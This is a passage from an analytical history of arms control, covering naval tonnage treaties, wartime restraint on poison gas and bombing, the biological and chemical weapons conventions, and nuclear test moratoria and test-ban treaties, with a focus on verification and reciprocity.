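| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 22 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 10 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 10 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 10 | 60,000 |

The treaty named every ship that each country could keep. With a few agreed exceptions, Britain, the United States and Japan had to dispose of the rest, including those under construction. They had six months from the treaty taking effect to remove the guns, ammunition and other essential equipment from these ships, and eighteen months to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets. With few exceptions, no signatory could begin building a new capital ship for ten years. After that, a navy could replace its ships once they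 were twenty years old.

Tonnage gave the negotiators a single unit for comparing very different fleets. They could argue over one number for each country instead of deciding how many inches of armour were worth one gun, or how many old ships were worth a new one. Rivals could hardly have settled on a ratio of 5:5:3 by watching each other, because it is not an obvious line like "no gas". The negotiators also had to define the unit, since countries measured their ships differently. A ton meant 2,240 pounds, and a ship's standard displacement was its weight fully manned and equipped for sea, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Later treaties on nuclear weapons used counting rules for the same purpose.

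The negotiators still haggled even with tonnage as a common unit. Japan wanted to keep its new battleship *Mutsu*. According to the history site Naval Gazing (2018), the negotiators let Japan keep the ship in exchange for scrapping more old ones, but allowed the United States to finish two similar ships and Britain to build two new ones. Tonnage at least made it possible to work out what each side needed in return.

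The treaty also addressed political concerns, which Britain had refused to do on Germany's terms in 1912. It was one of the conference's three main agreements, which together aimed to reduce tension in Asia and the Pacific. The United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in many of their Pacific territories, which made it harder for either Western fleet to fight near Japan. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that the Japanese navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought the limits would make the American fleet less of a threat. He accepted an inferior ratio that Tirpitz would have resented, because he expected an unlimited race to leave Japan worse off.

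The treaty probably did more than record what the victors had already decided, because it required them to destroy ships already afloat and others on which they had spent heavily. Still, they might have cancelled many of their battleships without it, because the war had been expensive.

### Compliance without inspectors

The treaty required each country to tell the others when it authorised, started and completed a replacement ship, and to report the ship's tonnage, length, beam and draught. It did not provide for inspection. A ship displaces its own weight of water, so a rival's naval architects could use the reported dimensions to check the declared tonnage, but only roughly, because displacement also depends on the shape of the hull below the waterline.

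Rough checks were good enough to catch cheating on a dangerous scale. A secret 35,000-ton battleship would have added less than 7 per cent to the British or American allowance and 11 per cent to Japan's, and its builder would have had to hide it for years. A country had to give two years' notice before leaving the treaty, and battleships usually took longer than that to build. The other countries could therefore start building before its first new ship was ready.

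Understating a ship's weight was much easier than hiding the ship. Italy declared its *Zara*-class cruisers, and Japan its *Takao* class, at about 10,000 tons each, but the ships displaced more than 11,000. Foreign navies could count them without knowing their weight. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had to put into Gibraltar for repairs, where the British had a chance to see that it was too heavy. An extra thousand tons could allow thicker armour or more speed, but it did not change the balance between fleets.

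### Cruisers and the end of the limits

The treaty's larger weakness was that it did not limit the number of smaller warships, such as cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It counted a warship other than an aircraft carrier as a capital ship only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns bigger than 8 inches. A navy that could not add another battleship could still build as many 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns as it could afford, and the main navies were soon building cruisers to those limits. Carriers of 10,000 tons or less also did not count toward the carrier total.

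Tonnage was a poorer measure for cruisers than for battleships. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer large ones that could cross the Pacific. Equal totals would not have given the two countries equal security, and a conference at Geneva in 1927 failed largely over this difference.

The London Treaty of 1930 solved the problem by dividing cruisers by gun size and setting a separate total for each class. It also limited destroyers and submarines. Instead of one ratio for everything, Japan received about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, about 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. France and Italy did not accept the new totals. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also extended the pause in building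 capital ships to the end of 1936. The pause lasted about fifteen years, with some exceptions, whereas Germany had earlier refused to try one for a year.

Huntington's list of arms races, which Downs and colleagues reproduce, dates the end of the Japanese-American naval race to 1922 and the end of the Anglo-American one to 1930, the years of the two treaties. This suggests that the treaties helped end the races, though Huntington may have chosen those dates because of the treaties.

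In the 1930s Japan's navy, which had come to resent the lower ratio, demanded equality, and Britain and the United States refused. This fits Fearon's argument that the side which gets less from an unequal arrangement has more reason to abandon it. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the Washington limits lapsed at the end of 1936, together with most of the London Treaty.

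Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement treaty in 1936. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* gives the treaty's aims as limiting naval armament and exchanging information about construction. It set no ratios or limits on total tonnage, but it kept the 35,000-ton maximum for each battleship and lowered the maximum gun size to 14 inches. The lower gun limit depended on the other Washington powers also accepting it. Japan did not, so the limit went back up to 16 inches in 1937.

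## Chemical and biological weapons

The London Treaty of 1930 barred submarines from sinking a merchant or passenger ship without first providing for the safety of the people aboard. Governments had also tried to limit the use of poison gas and bombers. Britain and Germany entered the Second World War with all three limits in place, but only the limit on gas survived.

In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compares the three cases and points out that differences in what was at stake cannot explain the results, because all three come from the same war.

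| Limit | What the governments had agreed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No sinking of merchant ships without protecting the people aboard | Treaty rules of 1930, which Britain and Germany both endorsed in 1936 | Germany had largely abandoned it by October 1939, and Britain followed in spring 1940 |
| No bombing of civilians | No treaty, but an Anglo-German understanding at the start of the war | Britain began strategic bombing in May 1940, and each side had bombed the other's capital by the end of August |
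| No gas | The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which both sides reaffirmed when war began | It lasted throughout the war |

The submarine rules were in a treaty, yet they were the first to fail. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. Hitler had ordered submarine crews to obey the rules, and at first he did not believe that a German submarine was responsible. Britain treated the attack as deliberate and took defensive measures, which German submariners cited as a reason to attack merchant ships freely.

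### Gas and bombs

Schelling attributed the restraint on gas to the simplicity of the limit. Other rules, such as gas only against soldiers, gas only in defence, or no gas without warning, might have been fairer, but a wrong guess about which one the other side had in mind could have ruined the chance of any limit. Violations of "no gas" were also easy to detect, since troops attacked with gas would usually know within hours.

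A ban on bombing civilians was harder to interpret. Governments generally regarded people who worked directly for the war effort as legitimate targets, and many of these people worked in cities. Bomber crews could also miss by miles. Germany bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, and historians still dispute whether they were defended cities and therefore permissible targets.

On the night of 11 May 1940, British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach in western Germany, possibly by accident. Four days later the British government approved a bombing campaign against Germany. Germany did not retaliate in kind, and one of Hitler's generals later said that Hitler had attributed the raids to someone losing his head. Neither side had yet bombed the other's capital. Then on 24 August twelve German bombers overshot factories and oil refineries about twenty miles east of London and hit the city instead, killing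 four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and Britain sent about a hundred bombers to Berlin. The reprisals that followed ended the remaining restraint.

"No bombs on capitals" was about as simple as "no gas", so simplicity alone cannot explain why only the limit on gas lasted. The British could quickly see where the bombs had fallen, but they could not tell whether Germany had meant to drop them there. Legro suspects that Churchill knew the bombing was an accident and wanted an excuse to bomb Berlin. The raid was too small to look like a deliberate change of policy, and Churchill had already discussed bombing Berlin in July and given 1 September as a planning date.

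### The threat of retaliation

The Geneva Protocol did not stop governments from making and storing gas, so each side could keep enough to retaliate. Legro (2000) reports in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces. Germany also had a growing shortage of raw materials, and when the war began it could not yet deliver many of its newest chemical agents.

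Countries that could not retaliate in kind were more vulnerable to gas attacks. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol, and Japan used gas in China. Ethiopian and Chinese troops also had little protection, which made gas more effective against them.

In 1942, when Stalin feared a German gas attack, Churchill extended Britain's threat of retaliation to protect the Soviet Union. He promised that the Allies would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviets. This alarmed the British chiefs of staff, partly because Britain had no way to check a Soviet report of a gas attack, and acting on a false report could have started the gas war that the promise was meant to prevent.

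### Gas incidents that nobody answered

Gas killed people in Europe during the Second World War. In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and caused several German casualties. The German army correctly assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered this, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In the summer of 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but the army decided that it lacked objective evidence of the attacks and conceded only that one gas bomb might have fallen.

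The worst incident was in December 1943, when German aircraft bombing the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The Allies had brought the bombs in case Germany used gas first. By Legro's account, soldiers and about 1,000 civilians died in the port and town, many of them from contaminated water and air. The Allies censored reports of the injuries. When they realised they could not keep the accident secret, they prepared a statement that they would not use gas unless the enemy did so first. At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical munitions and gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart it was an accident, and the German commander believed him.

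A simple limit is vulnerable to incidents like these because any use of gas looks like a violation. The limit survived because both sides ignored or concealed evidence that might have led to retaliation. They were slow to retaliate, like the laboratory players who knew that some moves were accidental. Either side would have noticed a large gas attack, but not looking too closely at small ones probably made restraint safer.

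### Military culture

Britain and Germany forgave these incidents, although Britain had retaliated for a raid that killed four people in London. Legro attributes the difference to each military service's beliefs about the right way to fight, an argument that *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) develops at greater length. In his account, if a forbidden weapon suits those beliefs, commanders treat an accident as a deliberate attack and press for escalation. Otherwise, they accept that it was an accident and try to keep it quiet.

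Since the First World War, the Royal Air Force had taught that bombing could win a war by breaking the enemy's morale. Churchill had opposed unrestricted bombing as late as 7 May 1940, but when he became prime minister a few days later, he found that Britain was better prepared to bomb Germany than to attack it in any other way. The German air force had trained mainly to support the army and was less interested in bombing cities. Neither army liked gas. British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it, and German commanders relied on fast advances, which gas would slow down.

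Legro tests this explanation against three others in seven episodes from the war. The first attributes escalation to the confusion of battle, and the second to each side's fear that the other will strike first. The third holds that all armed forces want freedom to act and tend to escalate in line with their routines. In Legro's scoring, the cultural explanation correctly predicts all seven outcomes, the third rival predicts three, and the other two predict two each. This result is less decisive than it looks, because Legro developed the cultural theory and also decided what each rival would predict. All seven episodes also involve the same two countries.

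Stronger evidence for Legro is that the services did not simply want whatever was most useful. Until the late 1930s the Royal Navy expected Japan to be its main opponent. Japan depended heavily on merchant shipping, and Britain could not afford enough battleships to fight it in the Pacific. Yet the navy did not seriously consider using cheaper submarines to blockade Japan, because it thought of them as weapons for weaker countries.

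With gas, it is harder to separate culture from fear of retaliation. In 1942 British officials had little doubt that Japan was using gas in China, but the army preferred to ignore it because India was vulnerable to gas attacks. Legro notes that the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence in June 1944, when India was no longer at risk, and concludes that they disliked gas itself. But German flying bombs had begun hitting London that month, so the chiefs still had a practical reason to avoid a gas war. Culture probably made it easier for them to overlook violations, which was also prudent given Germany's ability to retaliate.

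### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without requiring the Soviet Union to do the same. In 1972, both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975. Members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. They could complain to the United Nations Security Council about a violation, but the convention did not give anyone the right to inspect laboratories.

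The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but allows members to keep dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes. A laboratory could grow anthrax to test a vaccine or to fill a bomb. Whether it is complying depends on how much it grows and why, and an outsider cannot see either. This makes the ban less simple than a rule of "no gas" on a battlefield, and much harder to check.

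The Soviet Union kept working on biological weapons after signing the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of declassified American documents, Wampler and Blanton (2001) call the Soviet effort unparalleled in scope. The United States learned much of this only after Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, defected. In the 1980s the Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union of running a large secret programme, but had understated its scale.

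### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. A Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany published the first brief report that October. American analysts then re-examined satellite images from that spring and saw what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19. They concluded that anthrax spores had escaped from a weapons laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which was believable because anthrax was common among animals in the region.

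The Central Intelligence Agency asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to review its evidence. Much of it was second-hand, and Meselson was not convinced. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Soviet doctors brought autopsy data to the United States and said that 79 of the 96 cases they reported came from eating infected meat. Meselson told a Senate hearing the following year that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

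The dispute lasted until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, told President Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were correct. In May he said publicly that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause."

Meselson could not visit Sverdlovsk until that June. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) relied on interviews, gravestones, pathologists' notes and a list of the dead. It mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been in the first days of April. Sixty were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line,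 up to about 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, but rarely during the rest of the month. Five reservists who later fell ill had also started classes at a neighbouring army base that Monday. The spores must have escaped from the military site that day.

This settled where the anthrax came from, but not what the laboratory was doing with it. Meselson estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram had escaped, which could have come from defensive research the convention allows. American weapons experts thought pounds of it must have escaped. Alibekov said that Compound 19 was producing anthrax on an industrial scale, and people who had worked in the Soviet programme later attributed the release to maintenance staff failing to replace a filter. According to Wampler and Blanton, a Russian general responsible for biological defence was still denying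 the story in 1998.

About seventeen years passed between the convention coming into force and Yeltsin's admission. Under the earlier condition for restraint, with the same payoffs, a government that expected to cheat for seventeen years without a response would hold back only if it discounted the future by no more than about 4 per cent a year. This may overstate the incentive to hold back, because the Soviet Union never faced retaliation in kind. The United States made accusations throughout the 1980s but did not rebuild its own biological weapons. After the accident, the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where a new plant could make an estimated 300 tons in 220 days.

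Governments later spent more than six years negotiating a verification protocol that would have required members to declare certain laboratories and open them to visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. The risk to secrets is an example of Coe and Vaynman's transparency cost. The negotiations ended without a protocol.

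Governments are still discussing verification under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a working group that has spent four years preparing recommendations on verification and six other subjects for a review conference in 2027. After its August meeting, the group had five days of negotiations left. In December, UN secretary-general António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

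### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol left governments free to keep chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans the production of new ones and requires members to declare their stocks and production plants and destroy their existing weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to verify the destruction and to routinely inspect declared military sites and civilian chemical plants.

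A member that suspects another of hiding something can request a challenge inspection at short notice, even at an undeclared site. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A government that asks for an inspection may have to reveal what its intelligence services know, and risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing.

On 7 July 2023 the OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of the chemical weapons stocks that members had declared. An American government editorial published by VOA quotes a statement that this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction. The American work alone had taken more than 30 years, and such a large and slow operation gave inspectors plenty to observe. Biological weapons would be harder to verify this way, because a laboratory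 that destroyed its stocks could grow more from a small sample.

The OPCW could confirm only the destruction of what governments had declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and by the following year inspectors had verified the destruction of its declared stocks. Koblentz's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) recounts that President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons in the civil war. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared. This happened thirteen years after Syria joined, and only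 after a new government began to cooperate.

The US State Department also accused Russia in May 2024 of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, in Ukraine. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that Russian chemical attacks there had become widespread. Russia denies the accusations. If they are true, Russia is using chemical weapons against an opponent that has none, as Italy did in Ethiopia.

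Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) reports that China complained at an OPCW conference in November 2026 that Japan had missed its deadlines for destroying chemical weapons it had abandoned in China. Koblentz writes that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

### Whether military usefulness explains the difference

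Gas's limited military usefulness may explain why Britain and Germany did not use it against each other in the Second World War, but this is hard to treat as a separate explanation because usefulness depended partly on the victim's protection and ability to retaliate. German planners expected gas to clog supply lines and slow their advance, and in 1944 the British chiefs of staff did not want bombers to carry gas in place of explosives that they knew would work. Yet both countries spent heavily on preparing for gas warfare. British tests in the winter of 1939–40 led officials to call gas "a potential weapon of great value", and the head of German chemical warfare thought a surprise gas attack would give the attacker a clear advantage. Italy and Japan evidently found gas useful enough to use against opponents who had little protection and no means of retaliation.

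Usefulness explains even less about states' decisions on biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons and could have decided they did not need anthrax as well, but the United States gave up its programme while the Soviet Union built the largest in history. Legro's argument about military culture might help explain why they judged the same weapon so differently. Secrecy allowed the Soviet Union to pursue its programme while still benefiting from American restraint.

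The restraint on gas in the Second World War covered only its use. Neither side tried to limit the other's stocks, which would hardly have been possible without inspectors. Germany made a nerve agent, tabun, that Allied intelligence largely missed. The Biological Weapons Convention tried to limit possession, which was just as hard to see. The contrast between gas and germs therefore largely reflects the difference between limiting use and limiting possession, and it supports Vaynman and Volpe's suggestion that governments should limit use when they cannot monitor possession. But seeing a violation is not enough if nobody can or will respond to it. Doctors could examine the victims of Syrian gas attacks and journalists could film them, yet Assad continued the attacks for years.

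## Nuclear tests

A nuclear explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away, whereas outsiders can detect almost nothing from a laboratory growing anthrax. Governments have tried to stop nuclear testing through parallel promises, treaties and a mixture of the two, so these methods can be compared on a single activity. Countries have carried out 2,056 test explosions since 1945, including 1,030 by the United States, according to *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (Giacomo, 2025).

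### Soviet concessions in 1955

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted several disarmament proposals that Western governments had been pressing on it, including their ceilings on the size of armies. It also proposed an early end to nuclear tests, and offered to let inspectors watch ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields. A government playing tit-for-tat should have offered something in return. Instead, in September the American delegation placed a "reservation" on all its earlier positions, so it no longer stood by the proposals the Soviet Union had accepted.

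*Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 1990) uses declassified American documents to argue that the United States did not want an agreement at the time. The negotiations were therefore a game of deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and no pattern of Soviet concessions would have produced an agreement. In June 1955 President Eisenhower had approved the conclusion that a moratorium on hydrogen bomb tests was against American interests unless it came with comprehensive, verified disarmament. Soviet leaders could not have known how firmly American leaders held these views. One of the documents Evangelista used, a memorandum by the defence secretary, was not fully public until July 1989.

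Evangelista criticizes both of the main theories of reciprocal restraint. Tit-for-tat treats each government as a single player and so overlooks domestic pressure to keep arming. GRIT, the strategy of announced concessions, assumes that individual leaders' mistrust is the main obstacle and that concessions can reduce it. In 1955, which officials and interests had influence in Washington mattered more than leaders' mistrust.

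Another reading of the documents is possible. The Soviet Union acknowledged in its own proposal that a state could make nuclear weapons in secret despite international controls. A government that wanted mutual disarmament but could not verify it might also have refused, and its refusal would have looked much the same to Moscow.

### The moratorium of 1958

Pressure to stop testing grew after 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and appealed to the other nuclear powers to do the same. It had finished its largest series of tests days earlier, and the United States was about to begin its own series. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), Eisenhower complained that the Soviet promise came "in bold headlines", with a warning in small type that the Soviet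 Union might test again if the Americans went ahead.

Each side preferred to stop testing just after its own tests and just before its rival's. That spring, American science advisers reported that a halt after the coming test series would preserve the country's technical lead for at least several years.

Scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out what a monitoring system could detect. They agreed unanimously that about 170 land stations and ten ships would have a good chance of detecting explosions as small as one to five kilotons. A kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about fifteen kilotons. Underground tests were hard to identify because their shock waves resemble those of earthquakes. The scientists expected that 20 to 100 events a year equivalent to five kilotons or more would remain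 unidentified, and that inspectors would have to visit some of the sites.

In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower welcomed the finding that supervising a test ban was technically possible, especially because Soviet experts agreed. He offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Both countries then hurried to finish tests before the talks opened on 31 October.

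The Soviet Union did not finish its tests in time, and tested again in the first days of November. Eisenhower protested in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) and declared that the United States was no longer bound by its offer, but he continued the suspension for the time being. The Soviet tests stopped. The moratorium lasted almost three years, but it would have ended in less than a week if he had resumed testing at once, as his own condition, read strictly, allowed.

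Meanwhile, the treaty talks ran into trouble over underground tests. New American data suggested that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic about telling explosions from earthquakes. In 1959, American scientists also calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity might produce a signal 300 times weaker than the same bomb packed tightly in rock, an effect called decoupling. In theory, a country could use it to secretly violate a treaty with a substantial test, although digging the cavity would be a huge job.

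On 29 December 1959, with his offer about to expire, Eisenhower said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce any resumption in advance. The Soviet government had said that it would not test unless the Western powers did. The moratorium now had no end date or written terms, and each side's promise allowed it to resume testing under certain conditions.

France, which had made no promise to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and tested three more by April 1961. It was an American ally, so Soviet officials could argue that the West was gaining from French tests while the Soviet Union held back. But neither superpower could make France stop, and retaliating would have ended the restraint between the two. The Soviet Union waited eighteen months after the first French test before resuming its own, which suggests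 that the French tests were more an excuse than a reason. By then the superpowers were in a crisis over Berlin, and Soviet weapon designers had new bombs to try.

### Preparing behind a moratorium

The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would test again, and did so on 1 September. It set off more than fifty explosions in about two months, including one of some fifty megatons, the largest in history. The United States answered with an underground test on 15 September but was not ready to test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

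According to the physicist Andrei Sakharov, Khrushchev told Soviet weapon scientists about his decision to resume nuclear testing on 10 July, seven weeks before the first explosion. Many Americans believed that such a large series of tests must have taken far longer to prepare, and that the Soviet Union had been negotiating in bad faith. Both accounts could be true, since laboratories can design bombs and build instruments before political leaders decide to test.

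The moratorium's main weakness was that each side could see whether the other had tested but not whether it was preparing to, and neither had promised not to prepare. A side that was ready could gain months of tests before its rival caught up. A government that meant to keep its word also had good reason to prepare, in case its rival resumed testing, so even a rival that knew about all the preparations could not have told from them what they were for. President Kennedy concluded in March 1962 that the United States should "never … offer again an uninspected moratorium". He added that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on experiments that might never take place. If he was right, a long pause would favour the Soviet Union even if both sides began it with the same intentions.

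The United States had also done work close to what the moratorium banned. While it lasted, scientists at Los Alamos secretly conducted 35 experiments that each released fission energy equivalent to less than half a pound of TNT. American officials did not count these as weapon tests, but Soviet officials might have if they had learned of them.

CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of attempts at nuclear cooperation between great powers, rates the moratorium as partly successful, then a failure. That seems fair, because parallel declarations stopped a conspicuous activity for 34 months, through several diplomatic crises, but could not reassure either side about what would happen next.

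### How many inspections

A complete ban still depended on inspections of suspicious underground events. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory, along with some automatic seismic stations. The United States wanted eight to ten inspections and later lowered its demand to seven. Khrushchev believed from conversations with American negotiators that three would be enough, and felt cheated when Washington asked for more.

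The gap between three and seven visits was smaller than it sounds. Suppose instruments recorded twenty unidentified events in a year and five were secret tests. If inspectors picked sites at random and always recognised a test, three visits would give them a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one, and seven visits a 92 per cent chance. If only one event was a test, the chances would be 15 and 35 per cent. By the thresholds worked out earlier, even 15 per cent could deter a patient government, while 35 per cent would not deter an impatient one. The number of visits therefore mattered mainly for potential cheats whose patience fell between these two cases.

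Yet neither side could easily change its number. Khrushchev regarded inspection as a cover for spying and had already had to persuade his colleagues to accept any inspections. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators thought even seven inspections were too few. No number between three and seven stood out as an obvious compromise, and the two sides had not agreed on how large an area each inspection could cover.

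### The treaty of 1963

They avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the ban. The idea was several years old. In July 1958 Willard Libby and Edward Teller, two prominent American supporters of testing, had suggested either capping each country's fallout at the equivalent of one megaton of fission a year, or banning all fallout outside the test site and allowing every country to test underground. The first option would have required each side to measure the other's fallout, while the second came close to a boundary that both could recognise.

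In September 1961, just as the Soviet test series began, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that would require no extra inspections. Khrushchev refused. The Western governments offered a similar treaty in August 1962, and he refused again. Both superpowers then completed large test series before the end of the year.

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming most Western radio broadcasts. Ten days after the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that did not cover underground tests. Negotiators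 finished the text in less than two weeks, and ministers from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August.

The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground if the debris stayed within the testing country's borders. It created no inspectorate because each side could watch for banned tests from outside with aircraft, ships, satellites and other sensors. As with gas in the Second World War, the limit rested on a difference in kind, not degree, and crossing it would leave evidence. Unlike the rule on gas, its exact boundary took years to negotiate.

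In return for supporting the treaty, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff obtained public promises that the United States would maintain its weapons laboratories, keep testing underground, improve its detection equipment and stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. These measures made it harder for either side to gain much by suddenly resuming tests, as the Soviet Union had in 1961. They also meant that the treaty did little to slow weapons development. Of the 1,030 American tests, about 800 took place underground, most of them after 1963.

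France and China did not sign the treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. The three signatories still complied. They accounted for enough of the fallout and the rivalry that the ban was worth keeping without the other two.

### Osgood's strategy and Etzioni's experiment

The psychologist Charles Osgood had set out the theory of GRIT a year before, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). Osgood thought that rivals were caught in a spiral of fear, in which each saw the other's defensive measures as threats. To reverse it, he proposed that one side announce concessions that were easy to verify and carry them out on schedule. The first concessions should be small enough to preserve the country's ability to retaliate, and later ones could be bolder if the rival reciprocated. If the rival tried to take advantage, the first side should resist firmly and then resume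 its concessions.

In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the events of 1963 as a partial test of this kind of theory. After Kennedy's speech, each side made a series of moves that the other matched. Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. The superpowers also stopped opposing each other on some minor issues at the United Nations, and by October the United States had agreed to sell the Soviet Union wheat. Etzioni concluded that symbolic gestures had lowered tension enough to make negotiation possible.

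Etzioni recognised that the steps required little sacrifice from either side. The United States still had plenty of data from its recent tests to analyse, and the Soviet Union was already moving from bombers to missiles. This is consistent with Osgood's advice to start small, but it doesn't show whether the method would work for concessions that required more sacrifice.

The effects of Kennedy's gestures are also hard to separate from those of other changes at the time. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China, whose delegates were in Moscow that July. The main result was a negotiated treaty that the West had been offering since 1961. Kennedy's promise on testing was conditional, too, so it resembled conditional reciprocity at least as much as GRIT.

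The Soviet concessions of 1955 got no response. In August 1985 Gorbachev unilaterally stopped Soviet tests, and he repeatedly extended the halt while inviting the United States to join. His government also let American scientists set up seismic instruments near its main test site. The Reagan administration wanted to go on testing and did not reciprocate, and Soviet tests resumed in February 1987. Gorbachev had followed Osgood's rules more closely than Kennedy had, but the rival's wishes seem to have mattered more than the quality of the gesture, as Evangelista's account of 1955 would predict.

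### From moratoria to a complete ban

In 1974 the superpowers agreed to their first new limit on nuclear testing since 1963, a cap of 150 kilotons on underground tests. Each could easily detect the other's explosions but had to estimate their size from seismic waves, which travel differently through different rock. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while many seismologists thought the administration was overestimating the yields. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed to measure some tests on site.

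The end of the Cold War then changed what governments wanted. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in 1990 and declared a moratorium the next year. The United States stopped in 1992 because Congress required it to, as the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) notes. President Bush had wanted to continue. Britain, which tested in Nevada, had to stop as well. When China tested in October 1993, President Clinton ordered preparations for a possible American test but did not carry one out. France ended its own pause in 1995, conducted six more tests and then stopped permanently. China stopped in July 1996.

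These moratoria survived tests that broke the general pattern because the main rivals no longer felt they had to match every explosion. They also gave negotiators in Geneva an existing practice to write into a treaty. The negotiating forum worked by consensus, so India was able to block the resulting Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty there. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3 in September 1996.

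The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not. This rule was meant to bring in every state with serious nuclear technology, but it gives each of them a veto. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly over doubts about verification. China has signed but not ratified it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

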